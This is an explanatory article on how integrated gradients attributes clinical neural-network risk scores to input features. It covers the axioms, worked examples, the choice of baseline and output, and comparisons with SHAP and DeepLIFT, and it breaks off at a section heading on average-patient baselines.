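# Integrated gradients in clinical risk models: what a top-feature ranking can and cannot show

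## Clinical risk models and the questions people ask of a feature ranking

A clinical risk model is a formula or computer program that uses facts about a patient to estimate the probability that the patient has a certain condition or will develop it. *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-AI)*, a 2021 plan for standards in this field, defines such a model as one that combines at least two predictors to estimate the risk of an outcome, such as a disease already present, a complication of surgery or a death in hospital. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists the Framingham risk score for cardiovascular disease and EuroSCORE II for cardiac surgery among the well-known examples. Doctors use the estimates to decide whether to order more tests, how closely to watch a patient, or whether to start a treatment.

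Many of these models are regression equations short enough to print, with one weight per predictor. A neural network instead passes the patient's data through layers of arithmetic with thousands of learned weights. Collins and colleagues observe that with flexible machine-learning models in general, it is sometimes unclear even which predictors are in use. Developers therefore run a second calculation on the finished network to find out which inputs mattered. One method, integrated gradients (IG), divides the network's output for one patient among the input features. Developers can combine these results over thousands of patients and rank the features to produce the kind of "top ten" table that appears in papers on clinical neural networks.

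### What a health record supplies

Clinical risk models use data from the electronic health record, which hospitals keep to treat patients and bill for their care. Laboratory values are timestamped numbers that exist only where a clinician ordered the test. Vital signs such as heart rate and blood pressure form time series, with few measurements on an ordinary ward and many in an operating room. Diagnoses, procedures and drugs are recorded as codes, with thousands of possible values. Administrative fields hold the patient's ZIP code, the day of admission, the scheduled operating room and the surgeon's name.

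Only part of the record describes the patient's body, and much of it documents what the staff decided to do. Shickel, Loftus and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic predictions of postoperative complications*, give the example of a patient with no bilirubin value before surgery, which indicates that someone decided to forgo liver tests. A network can learn from the missing value as readily as from a number.

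### A network that predicts nine complications

Shickel and colleagues built their network from the records of 56,242 adults who had 67,481 operations at the University of Florida's hospitals between June 2014 and September 2020. For each operation, it predicts nine outcomes: more than 48 hours in intensive care, more than 48 hours on mechanical ventilation, wound complications, neurological complications, cardiovascular complications, sepsis, acute kidney injury, venous thromboembolism (blood clots in the veins) and death in hospital. These outcomes differ greatly in frequency. In the test set, which consisted of the later operations, a third of operations led to a long intensive-care stay and 1.6% to death.

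The network receives 402 features from before the operation, of which 341 are continuous measurements, 42 are yes-or-no facts and 19 are categories. It also receives twelve signals from the operation at one-minute intervals, including heart rate, blood pressure, blood oxygen and the pressure in the breathing circuit. The other inputs from the operation are its duration and the totals for blood loss and urine output.

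Categories must be converted into numbers before a network can use them. For the 13 categorical features with few levels, each level is written as a row of zeros with a single 1 marking its position. Six others (ZIP code, attending surgeon, primary procedure, operating room, surgery type and surgeon specialty) have too many levels for that to work well, so the network learns an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a category or code inside the network. Each surgeon, for instance, has a list of 64 numbers that training adjusts to improve the predictions, and no single number in the list has a meaning that a doctor could look up.

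Shickel and colleagues replace each missing continuous value with the median from the development data. They also add a missingness indicator, an extra input that shows whether a value was measured or filled in. One indicator for each of the 383 continuous and yes-or-no features doubles the numerical inputs from before surgery to 766. The twelve signals likewise become 24 numbers per minute, so a three-hour series holds 4,320 numbers. A "heart rate" entry in a top-ten table therefore represents many inputs.

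An indicator that a value was measured can matter more than the value itself. In *Interpretable Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Dynamic Predictions of Postoperative Complications*, Shickel, Loftus and colleagues (2020) reported on an earlier version of the network, with a different architecture and a smaller cohort. The presence of a body mass index measurement from the year before surgery was among the four most important features for eight of the nine complications. The body mass index itself reached the top 20 for only one, death in hospital. A reader who sees "body mass index" in a ranking therefore has to know whether it refers to the patient's weight for height or to the fact that someone recorded it.

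The 2023 network processes preoperative and intraoperative data separately and combines them near the end. Ordinary layers compress the preoperative numerical features and embeddings into one summary. A recurrent network processes the intraoperative series one step at a time, once forwards and once backwards, updating a running summary as it goes. Nine attention components, one per complication, then each assign a weight to every minute and add the weighted minutes together. The components for sepsis and kidney injury can therefore weight the minutes differently, though both use the same output from the recurrent network.

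The network ends in nine heads, each of which predicts one outcome. A head takes the preoperative summary and its own outcome's intraoperative summary and produces a single number, the logit, which a final function converts into a probability between 0 and 1. A network that predicts several outcomes from shared internal layers is called a multi-task network.

### How accurate the network is

Shickel and colleagues trained their models on the 47,188 operations up to November 2018 and tested them on the 20,293 that followed. Their main measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who had the complication than to a randomly chosen one who did not. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. With all the data up to the end of surgery, the network reached 0.92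 for death in hospital and 0.77 for wound complications. A random forest, a comparison model that averages many decision trees, reached 0.83 and 0.71.

The network's advantage over XGBoost, which builds its trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors of the last, was smaller. The network did significantly better on three of the nine outcomes with the full data and on two with preoperative data alone. This agrees with *Which Method Best Predicts Postoperative Complications*, in which Fukuyo, Tokunaga and colleagues conclude that deep learning on tabular data alone does not consistently beat conventional models at this task.

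Training one network for all nine outcomes saved computation but did not significantly improve overall accuracy. With the full data, AUROC rose slightly for some outcomes and fell slightly for others, and none of the differences was significant. The multi-task network was clearly more accurate only when the networks used intraoperative signals alone, and then only for sepsis (0.80 against 0.78) and venous thromboembolism (0.74 against 0.71). To gauge uncertainty, Shickel and colleagues repeated each prediction 100 times with random parts of the network switched off. With the full data, the multi-task predictions varied more than those of the single-outcome networks for all nine complications.

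Results from intensive care look similar. *Multi-task Prediction of Organ Dysfunction in ICUs* (Roy and Mincu, 2021) describes a network that predicts six endpoints, including kidney injury, mechanical ventilation and death. Roy and Mincu warn that tasks sharing a network often impair one another, an effect known as negative transfer. Their design lets each task take its own route through the shared layers, but its gains over single-task networks were still modest except where training labels were scarce. *Risk prediction models for macrovascular complications in type 2 diabetes mellitus*, a review of cardiovascular risk prediction, still places multi-task prediction at an early stage of clinical translation. The Florida network was built from one institution's past records and has not been tested on live data.

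AUROC also does not measure calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed risk, because it depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients. Shickel and colleagues do not list calibration among the performance measures in their methods. It may be a concern because they weighted training cases in inverse proportion to frequency, to keep the network from neglecting rare outcomes. If they applied the weights within each outcome, one death would count about as much as 59 survivals. Weighting of this kind tends to push the scores for rare outcomes above the true rates. This matters for explanations because an attribution method divides up whatever score the head produces, even if that score is inflated.

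### From one patient's scores to a ranking

An attribution score is the share of a model's output for one patient that a method assigns to one input feature. Suppose the network computes a much higher risk of kidney injury for a patient than for a reference input, called the baseline. The attribution scores divide that difference among the input features, such as a laboratory value or the planned procedure, and are negative for features that lowered the output. Because the network has nine heads, each patient has nine sets of scores, and a fast heart rate may count heavily in one set and hardly at all in another.

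A per-patient explanation is one such set, for one person and one outcome. A cohort-level explanation combines the sets of many patients, usually as a top-feature ranking. Shickel and colleagues publish nine of these rankings, one for each complication, compiled over the whole test set. A cohort-level ranking need not match the ranking for any patient in the cohort. A feature can rank high because it shifts nearly everyone's output a little or a few patients' output a lot.

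### Four questions about one line in a table

Serum creatinine, a waste product that doctors measure to assess kidney function, is the top-ranked feature for acute kidney injury. A clinician who sees this ranking may have any of four questions about it, and can't tell from the wording of a top-ten table which of them it addresses.

The question *Which inputs moved this output?* is about a single calculation that the network has already made. For example, when the network gives a patient a high score for kidney injury, her surgeon may want to know how much of the score comes from her creatinine and how much from the operation she is about to have. Answering this requires a breakdown of the score by input, relative to a stated baseline, and some check that the breakdown reflects what the network computed.

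*What would change the output?* The surgeon may ask instead whether the score would fall if the creatinine were half as high. The direct way to answer this counterfactual question is to change the value and run the network again. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, distinguish two forms. "What if" starts from a change and asks for the result, while "How to be that" starts from a desired result and asks what change, often the smallest, would reach it. People ask the second when they seek recourse, according to *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), so an explanation should focus on changes they can act on. For a patient awaiting an operation, these could include stopping smoking but not a change in age.

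*How does the model reach its answer?* Creatinine might affect the prediction on its own, only in older patients, or only above some threshold. The embedding for a surgeon might encode the kind of case that surgeon takes. Finding out requires examining the network's internal workings or building a simpler model that imitates it closely. Liao and colleagues match this question to global feature importance, which includes top-ten lists, and to decision trees and if-then rules that approximate the whole model. The trees and rules show much more of the model's logic than a list of weights does.

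The question *What causes the complication in the patient?* is about kidneys, and the network can at most suggest an answer. The evidence has to come from outside the model, from a randomised trial or an observational study that accounts for the other differences between patients. The question falls outside the scheme of Liao and colleagues, who drew up a bank of user questions from the technical literature and then discussed it with 20 designers at IBM. Their nine initial categories all concern the AI system, including its training data, performance and logic.

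The four questions are easy to confuse in papers. The methods section of Shickel and colleagues describes IG as an analysis of model outputs for a given input and a baseline. In the abstract, the same analysis "identified potentially modifiable risk factors for each complication", which is a claim about patients and what might help them.

Ren, Adiyeke and colleagues (2026), whose team overlaps with the first, trained XGBoost models on hospital encounters from 14 institutions for *MySurgeryRisk Model Predictions of Postoperative Complications and Mortality*. They ranked the features with SHAP, a different attribution method. When they added the surgeon's identity as an input, it became the top feature for acute kidney injury and the second for almost every other outcome, while accuracy stayed nearly the same. They say this highlights the impact of clinician-specific factors, such as technical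 proficiency, on patients' recovery. But surgeons also differ in the patients they accept, and separating that from skill requires data on comparable patients under different surgeons, which a chart of SHAP values does not contain.

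## Computing integrated gradients for one patient

To work out how much of a kidney-injury score comes from creatinine, a developer can start from the gradient, a list of slopes showing how fast the output changes when each input changes slightly. In a regression equation, a feature's slope is its weight, and analysts multiply the weight by the feature's value to see what it adds to one prediction. Doing the same for a network, with the gradient at the patient's data in place of the weights, fails wherever the output levels off, because the slopes there are near zero even for features that contributed to the score.

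### Where the plain gradient fails

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a network with one input, $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$. ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the curve is flat, so the gradient is 0 and $x$ receives no credit, even though increasing $x$ from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

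A risk model can level off in the same way. If a network has learned that risk rises steeply with creatinine up to some value and hardly at all above it, the gradient for creatinine will be close to zero in patients with the worst kidney function, even though creatinine raised their predicted risk more than any other feature.

Changing one feature at a time doesn't always help either. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) describe a small network whose output is the sum of two inputs, capped at 1. When both inputs are 1, the gradient is zero for each of them, and setting either one to 0 leaves the output at 1. Both methods could likewise miss the importance of two laboratory tests that signal the same problem.

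Integrated gradients starts at the baseline, moves all the features together towards the patient's values, and adds up the slopes along the way, so it includes slopes from outside the flat region. In the one-input example with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the whole rise in the output. In the capped sum, each input gets a score of 0.5.

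### The formula and why the scores add up

Sundararajan and colleagues define the score of feature $i$ as

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the output to explain, such as the logit from the kidney-injury head. The patient's inputs are $x$ and the baseline's are $x'$. The number $\alpha$ marks a position on the straight line between them, from the baseline at 0 to the patient at 1. The fraction is the slope of the output with respect to feature $i$ at that position, and the integral averages this slope over the whole line. The factor in front, the patient's value minus the baseline value, converts the average slope into units of output. Because of this factor, a feature whose value equals its baseline value always scores zero, however heavily the network relies on it.

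Completeness, the property that the scores sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, follows in three steps. First, write $g(\alpha)$ for the output at position $\alpha$ on the line, so that $g(0) = F(x')$ and $g(1) = F(x)$. Second, as $\alpha$ increases, every feature moves at once, and the chain rule of calculus adds up their effects:

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

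The third step is to integrate both sides from 0 to 1. The left side becomes $g(1) - g(0)$, the model's output for the patient minus its output for the baseline. Each term of the sum on the right becomes the IG score of one feature.

The derivation assumes that the slopes exist and that adding them up recovers the change in the output. ReLU networks have kinks where the slope is undefined, and Sundararajan and colleagues required only that the function be continuous and have slopes almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021) point out in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* that this is too weak. Cantor's staircase climbs continuously from 0 to 1, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so its slopes add up to 0. Lerma and Lucas prove completeness if there is a limit on how steep the function can be and slopes exist at almost every point on the line itself.

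The second condition can fail for an ordinary function such as the larger of two inputs, $\max(x_1, x_2)$. With a baseline of (0, 0), the line to a patient at (1, 1) runs along the kink, so IG has no value. For a patient at (1.01, 1.00), all the credit goes to the first input, and at (1.00, 1.01) all of it goes to the second, though the output is the same. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) proves that in networks with ReLU or max functions, there may be no limit on how fast IG scores change as the input changes. Two nearly identical patients can therefore have different explanations for nearly identical risks.

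### A two-feature example by hand

Suppose a model for kidney injury has only two inputs, creatinine ($c$) and heart rate ($h$), both standardised so that 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Its logit is

$$F = -3 + 1.0c + 0.5h + 0.8ch$$

The last term is an interaction, so a fast heart rate raises the logit more when creatinine is high. The patient has $c = 2$ and $h = 1$, and the baseline is (0, 0). The logit is −3 at the baseline and −3 + 2 + 0.5 + 1.6 = 1.1 for the patient, so integrated gradients divides a difference of 4.1 between creatinine and heart rate.

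At position $\alpha$ on the line, creatinine is $2\alpha$ and heart rate is $\alpha$. The slope with respect to creatinine is $1.0 + 0.8h$, which is $1.0 + 0.8\alpha$ on the line and averages 1.4. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives creatinine a score of 2.8. The slope with respect to heart rate is $0.5 + 0.8c$, which is $0.5 + 1.6\alpha$ on the line and averages 1.3. The distance for heart rate is 1, so its score is 1.3. The two scores sum to 4.1, as completeness requires.

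Without the interaction, creatinine would have scored 2.0 and heart rate 0.5. The interaction adds 1.6 to the patient's logit, and each feature receives half of it. Lerma and Lucas explain the even split using the function $x_1 x_2$, with the route from the baseline to the patient drawn on a square. The first input's score is the area under the route and the second input's score is the area above it, so a straight route gives both inputs the same score.

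Once the interaction's 1.6 has been divided between the two scores, it can't be detected from them. A model with no interaction, $F = -3 + 1.4c + 1.3h$, gives this patient the same logit and the same two scores. But returning creatinine to its average lowers the logit by 2.8 in that model and by 3.6 in the original, where the change removes the whole interaction as well as creatinine's own effect. A clinician who read the score of 2.8 as the benefit of normalising creatinine would be right only for the model without the interaction. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions or the logic the network uses.

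### Step counts and the completeness check

A real network has no integral that anyone can solve on paper, so software replaces it with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues divide the line into $m$ equal steps, compute the gradient at the far end of each step, average the results and multiply by the distance:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i) \times \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

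With four steps in the two-feature example, the software would compute slopes at $\alpha$ = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The slopes for creatinine are 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8, which average 1.5 and give a score of 3.0. The slopes for heart rate are 0.9, 1.3, 1.7 and 2.1, which also average 1.5 and give a score of 1.5. The scores now sum to 4.5, although the logit changed by only 4.1. The sum is 0.4 too high because both slopes grow along the line and the software uses the slope at the end of each step, where it is largest.

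For this function the gap is 1.6 divided by the number of steps. With eight steps it is 0.2, just under 5% of the difference, and with fifty it is 0.03. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the approximation within 5%. They advise developers to compare the sum of the scores with $F(x) - F(x')$ and to add steps if the two disagree. They needed 100 to 1,000 steps for a machine-translation network, which they describe as highly nonlinear. That network was recurrent, as is the part of the Florida network that processes operating-room data, so a step count that suits a simple model may be too low there.

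Accuracy depends on where the points are placed as well as how many there are. In the example, four slopes, one from the middle of each step, would give exactly 2.8 and 1.3, because the slopes change at a constant rate. Gauss–Legendre quadrature extends this idea by choosing positions and weights that give exact answers for a wide range of smooth curves. Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *CardioLoom*, used it with 128 points to explain a network that makes diagnoses from electrocardiograms. Their baseline was a recording of all zeros, and they kept an example only if the gap was at most 15% of the change in the network's score. This limit is looser than Sundararajan and colleagues' 5%, and it allows an error as large as the entire score of many individual features.

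A percentage limit is also unreliable when the patient's output is close to the baseline's. Large positive and negative scores can cancel to a total near zero, so even a small numerical error is a large percentage of that total. Yu and colleagues add a very small number to the denominator, which prevents division by zero but leaves the percentage unstable. An additional limit in logit units, such as 0.05, would handle these cases.

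The check covers only the total. Scores of 4.1 for creatinine and 0 for heart rate would pass, and so would scores in which an error of +0.5 in one feature offsets an error of −0.5 in another. Doubling the number of steps and comparing the individual scores is a stricter test of the arithmetic. Neither test shows whether the baseline was sensible, since completeness holds for any baseline.

### The axioms and what each excludes

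Sundararajan and colleagues argue from mathematical properties, which they call axioms, because when an explanation looks wrong, it is hard to tell whether the attribution method is at fault or the network really behaves that way. The axioms rule out some faults in the method.

Sensitivity requires that if the patient and baseline differ in only one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score. The plain gradient breaks this rule in the levelling-off example. A companion axiom, often called dummy, requires a score of zero for any feature that never affects the output.

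Implementation invariance requires that two networks with the same output for every possible input receive the same scores, even if their layers are arranged differently. IG satisfies this axiom because gradients depend only on the function a network computes. DeepLIFT, the method Shrikumar and colleagues propose, violates it because its scores depend on how a network's layers are arranged. The axiom does not cover two networks that agree on most patients but not on every input, which is the usual result of training a model twice.

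Linearity requires that if a hospital averages the logits of two networks, each feature's score for the combined model is the average of its scores for the two networks. It also requires every score to double when the model's output doubles. Scores converted into percentages of each patient's total don't satisfy linearity, because the percentages stay the same when the output doubles.

Symmetry requires that two features with interchangeable roles in the function receive equal scores if their values match each other in the patient and in the baseline. This excludes methods that move the features from baseline to patient in a fixed order. In the two-feature example, moving creatinine first gives creatinine a score of 2.0 and heart rate 2.1, while moving heart rate first gives them 3.6 and 0.5, because the feature that moves last receives the whole interaction.

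### How mathematicians corrected the uniqueness claim

Sundararajan and colleagues originally justified IG by arguing that no other method has all these properties. Their argument relied on two claims, both of which turned out to be false as stated. The first was that only path methods, which add up gradients along some route from baseline to patient, satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. The second was that IG, which follows a straight line, is the only path method that preserves symmetry.

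The first relied on a theorem from economics about dividing the cost of a joint project among its participants. Lundstrom and colleagues found that this theorem does not apply to neural networks. In cost sharing, the total never falls when someone asks for more, and nobody's share is negative, whereas a network's risk estimate can fall as a feature rises, and feature scores can have either sign. Once negative scores are possible, a route that doubles back also satisfies all four axioms, even though it can give a feature a negative score in a function that only rises. Lundstrom and colleagues exclude such routes by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, under which no feature may have a negative score if the output never falls as features move from the baseline towards the patient. With this addition, every method that satisfies completeness, linearity and dummy is an average over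 routes that never double back.

Lerma and Lucas refuted the second claim by constructing a curved route that preserves symmetry. The symmetry axiom constrains two features only when they have equal values in the patient and equal values in the baseline. When the values differ, as with a creatinine of 2 and a heart rate of 1, the route can curve without violating the axiom. Lerma and Lucas call their counterexample artificial and see no reason to stop using the straight line.

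Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, closed the gap with an axiom about units, affine scale invariance. Recording a temperature in Celsius instead of Fahrenheit must not change the scores, provided the model and baseline are converted to match. This axiom is easy to accept for a clinical model because laboratories report creatinine in different units. The axiom forces the route to keep the same shape whatever the patient's values, so a route that is straight in the symmetric cases must be straight in all of them. Among methods that follow a single route without doubling back, only IG satisfies both symmetry and affine scale invariance.

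That result depends heavily on the restriction to a single route, which excludes methods that average over several. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also prove results for a wider class of methods, but these rely on less familiar axioms. One of them, symmetric monotonicity, requires that if the output is never steeper in one feature than in another, the first must not score more per unit of change. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that any one attribution method is best for every purpose. A developer can learn from the corrected theorems which properties IG has, but still has to decide whether those properties suit the question.

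### Related methods

Several other methods divide an output in a similar way. All the methods in the table except gradient times input have a form of completeness, though they measure the total from different starting points.

| Method | What it computes for a feature | What the scores sum to | Work for one patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | Slope at the patient's data, times the feature's value | No fixed total | One gradient |
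| Integrated gradients | Average slope on the line from the baseline, times the distance | Patient's output minus baseline's output | One gradient per step |
| DeepLIFT | Change from a reference input, passed back through the layers | Patient's output minus reference output | One backward pass |
| SHAP | Average effect of revealing the feature, over all orders | Patient's output minus average output | Exponential if exact, so software approximates |
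| Expected gradients | IG averaged over many baselines | Patient's output minus the baselines' average output | One gradient per step for each baseline |

Gradient times input gives creatinine 3.6 and heart rate 2.1 in the two-feature example. The total is 5.7 because the method counts the interaction once for each feature. IG gives the same result with a baseline of zeros and a single step, so a developer who uses too few steps with that baseline unknowingly gets scores closer to gradient times input. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that gradient times input measures from an input of all zeros, whether or not anyone chose that reference. They also show that its scores can jump. If a unit outputs zero until its input passes 10 and then rises from zero, the input's score jumps from zero to about 10 at that point, although the output has barely changed.

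DeepLIFT starts from a reference input, which serves the same purpose as IG's baseline. It runs the network on the reference and on the patient and records how much each internal unit changes. Each unit gets a multiplier, which is the change in its output divided by the change in its input. DeepLIFT chains these multipliers backwards from the output to the features. Because the multipliers are ratios of whole changes, not slopes at a point, a feature can still get a nonzero score where the function is flat. In the one-input example, DeepLIFT gives $x$ a score of 1, as IG does.

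However, such ratios do not obey the chain rule, whereas slopes do. Sundararajan and colleagues construct two small networks, $\text{ReLU}(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2))$ and $\text{ReLU}(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2))$, which agree on every input. For $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, with a reference of zeros, both outputs rise from 0 to 1. In the first network, the input to the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1, so DeepLIFT halves everything it passes back, giving scores of 1.5 and −0.5. In the second, that input rises from 0 to 1 and the scores are 2 and −1. IG gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

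Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. For a model, the calculation switches features from their baseline values to the patient's values one at a time, records how much the output changes at each switch, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order. The two-feature example has two orders. Creatinine contributes 2.0 when it is switched first and 3.6 when it is switched second, an average of 2.8. Heart rate averages 1.3.

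These match the IG scores, but the agreement depends on the form of the function. Shapley values depend only on the outputs when each input is either at its baseline value or at the patient's, while IG depends on the gradients along the line between the two points. Suppose the function is the smaller of two inputs, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of zeros and a patient at (1, 3). The first input is smaller all along the line, so IG gives it a score of 1 and the second input 0. The Shapley values are 0.5 each, because the output stays at 0 until both inputs have switched to the patient's values. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, consider the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective. Shrikumar and colleagues object that giving all the credit to one input obscures that both matter, and they designed a variant of DeepLIFT to avoid this.

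*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) adapted Shapley values to prediction models under the name SHAP. SHAP replaces the single baseline with the model's average prediction when only some of the patient's values are known. It starts from the overall average prediction and records how the prediction changes as each value is added. Lundberg and Lee call their form of completeness "local accuracy".

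Their definition averages over one feature conditional on the known values of the others. Suppose that patients with a creatinine one standard deviation above average have, on average, a heart rate half a standard deviation above average, and vice versa. By this definition, creatinine scores 3.2 and heart rate 0.5 in the two-feature model, because a high creatinine already predicts a fast heart rate. But software often treats the features as independent, which returns the scores to 2.8 and 1.3. Two charts of SHAP values can therefore differ for the same model and patient.

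SHAP has a uniqueness theorem that includes an axiom called consistency, which says that if a feature's effect is at least as large in one model as in another for every combination of switched features, its score may not be smaller. IG violates this axiom. For example, take a baseline of (0, 0) and a patient at (1, 3). The functions $\min(x_1, x_2)$ and $x_1 x_2 / 3$ give identical outputs whenever each feature is set to either its baseline or its patient value, so consistency requires them to have the same scores, but IG gives (1, 0) for the first and (0.5, 0.5) for the second. Anyone who wants explanations to reflect how the model behaves between baseline and patient will count this as a strength of IG.

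Lundstrom and colleagues define expected gradients as the average of the IG scores over a distribution of baselines, and credit Erion and colleagues with the idea of using training examples as baselines. If we add a second baseline patient at (1, 1) to the two-feature example, IG from that baseline gives creatinine 1.8 and heart rate 0, because the two patients have the same heart rate. Averaging over both baselines gives 2.3 for creatinine and 0.65 for heart rate. These sum to 2.95, which is the patient's logit of 1.1 minus the baselines' average logit of −1.85.

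### Why IG costs less than SHAP on long records

A single backward pass through a network computes the slopes for all inputs. An IG calculation with 50 steps therefore needs 50 gradient computations whether the record has ten numbers or ten thousand. Each pass is slower for a longer record, but software can process many steps together as a batch.

Shapley values have no such shortcut for a general model. $M$ features have $2^M$ combinations of switched and unswitched values. For the 4,320 numbers that describe three hours of surgery in the Florida network, that count has 1,301 digits. Even one order of switching takes 4,320 runs of the network, and a usable average needs many orders. Kernel SHAP, an approximation by Lundberg and Lee, runs the model on a sample of combinations and fits a weighted linear regression whose coefficients estimate the Shapley values. It needs fewer runs than sampling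 whole orders, but in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) still judged it computationally infeasible for hospital time series. Their IG calculations on such data used 50 steps.

Switching also creates unrealistic patient records. Halfway through an order, a record may hold the patient's heart rate for one minute and the baseline's for the next. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that such mixtures, unlike anything in the training data, could distort the scores. IG has a milder version of this problem, since a point halfway along the line can have a value of 0.5 for a diagnosis coded as 0 or 1.

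Developers can reduce the computation SHAP requires by switching inputs in groups. If each of the twelve signals from the operating room counts as one feature, there are only 4,096 combinations, but the explanation no longer distinguishes one minute from another. Deep SHAP, also by Lundberg and Lee, instead passes DeepLIFT's multipliers back through the network, with the average input as the reference. IG does not work for models built from decision trees, such as the XGBoost models of Ren and colleagues, because their output moves in jumps and the gradient between the jumps is zero.

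## Choosing the output and the baseline

To use integrated gradients, the developer must choose the output $F$ and the baseline $x'$. Either choice can reverse a ranking, so a top-ten table means little to a reader who doesn't know both choices.

### Which prediction to explain

To explain a network with nine heads, a developer picks one head and runs IG on its output, so nine outcomes take nine runs.

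The developer also chooses when in the patient's care the model makes its prediction. Shickel and colleagues trained one version of their network for use before an operation and another for use at the end of it, and applied IG to the later version. Its top feature for predicting a long intensive-care stay is peak inspiratory pressure, a ventilator reading from the operating room. The earlier version has no readings from the operation, so a surgeon who consults it the day before can't use the published table to explain the risk it predicts.

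### Logit or probability

A developer can apply IG to a head's logit or to the probability that the sigmoid function, $p = 1/(1 + e^{-F})$, computes from it. In the two-feature example, the patient's logit was 1.1 (a probability of 0.75) and the baseline's was −3 (a probability of 0.05). On the logit scale, creatinine scored 2.8 and heart rate 1.3. On the probability scale, they scored about 0.47 and 0.23, which sum to 0.70.

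Heart rate's share of the total rises slightly, from 32% to 33%, when the output is the probability instead of the logit. By the chain rule, the slope of the probability is the slope of the logit multiplied by $p(1-p)$, which is largest at a probability of 0.5 and close to zero near 0 and 1. IG on the probability scale therefore gives the most weight to the part of the line where the risk passes through 50%. The risk reaches 50% about four-fifths of the way from the baseline to the patient, where the interaction has already made the slope for heart rate steep. If the logit were a plain weighted sum of the features, multiplying by $p(1-p)$ would scale all their attributions equally and the shares would not change.

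The choice between logit and probability matters more when a developer averages scores over many patients. Adding 2.3 to a logit multiplies the odds by ten, which raises one patient's risk from 0.1% to about 1% and another's from 50% to 91%. The two patients count equally in an average of logit scores, but the second counts about 46 times as much in an average of probability scores. For a rare outcome such as death in hospital, a ranking on the probability scale can mostly reflect a small group of very sick patients.

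Either scale is reasonable, since logit scores are not compressed at the extremes and probability scores are in the unit that clinicians read, but readers can't assume which one a paper used. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods by Sarpong and Commey (2026), uses the logit as the output for multiclass problems. In *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026) define IG for an output between 0 and 1. Shickel and colleagues describe heads that end in a sigmoid, but in their account of IG they don't state whether they applied it before or after the sigmoid.

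### Averaging and subtracting heads

Suppose the two-feature model has a second head, for sepsis, with the logit

$$G = -2 + 0.2c + 1.5h$$

For the same patient and the same baseline of zeros, the sepsis head gives creatinine a score of 0.4 and heart rate 1.5. Heart rate therefore leads for sepsis, while creatinine leads for kidney injury. If a developer averages the scores from the two heads into one list, creatinine gets 1.6 and heart rate 1.4. Creatinine then ranks first, and a reader can't tell from the list that heart rate contributes almost four times as much as creatinine to the sepsis score.

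*APRICOT-Mamba* (Contreras, Silva and colleagues, 2024) includes lists built this way for APRICOT-M, an intensive care network trained on 142,062 admissions from 55 hospitals. The network uses the past four hours of vital signs, laboratory results, medications and assessment scores, along with facts such as age and chronic illness, to predict what will happen in the next four hours. Four of its nine outputs are for the patient's state (discharged, stable, unstable or dead), two are for changes between stable and unstable, and three are for starting mechanical ventilation, drugs that raise blood pressure, and continuous dialysis.

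To find out which features drive the network towards a more serious prediction, Contreras and colleagues averaged the IG scores for six of these outputs: unstable, change from stable to unstable, the three treatments, and death. The top features in all their cohorts were age, race, a coma score, lactate, sodium and a blood-clotting test.

Because IG is linear, this average is a valid explanation of the mean of the six outputs. But no clinician sees that mean, and the six outputs overlap. Contreras and colleagues define a patient as unstable if she is receiving any of the three treatments or a massive blood transfusion. A feature that predicts ventilation can therefore raise three of the six outputs (ventilation, unstable, and the change to unstable), while a feature that predicts only death raises one. If the scores keep their signs, a feature's positive score for one output can also cancel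 its negative score for another. Contreras and colleagues provide separate rankings for every prediction task in their supplement, which are more useful to a reader interested in one outcome.

They also recalibrated the network's outputs after training by fitting a separate curve to part of each validation dataset. Scores computed on the network's own output add up to a change in that output, not in the recalibrated risk that a clinician would see.

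Subtracting heads is often more useful than averaging them. Relative to the baseline, the patient's kidney-injury logit rises by 4.1 and her sepsis logit by 1.9, and a clinician may want to know why the first rises so much more. IG on $F - G$ attributes 2.4 to creatinine and −0.2 to heart rate, which sum to the gap of 2.2. Creatinine accounts for the whole gap, and heart rate narrows it because it adds a little more to sepsis than to kidney injury. This calculation is valid only if both heads use the same baseline.

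### The average patient as a baseline

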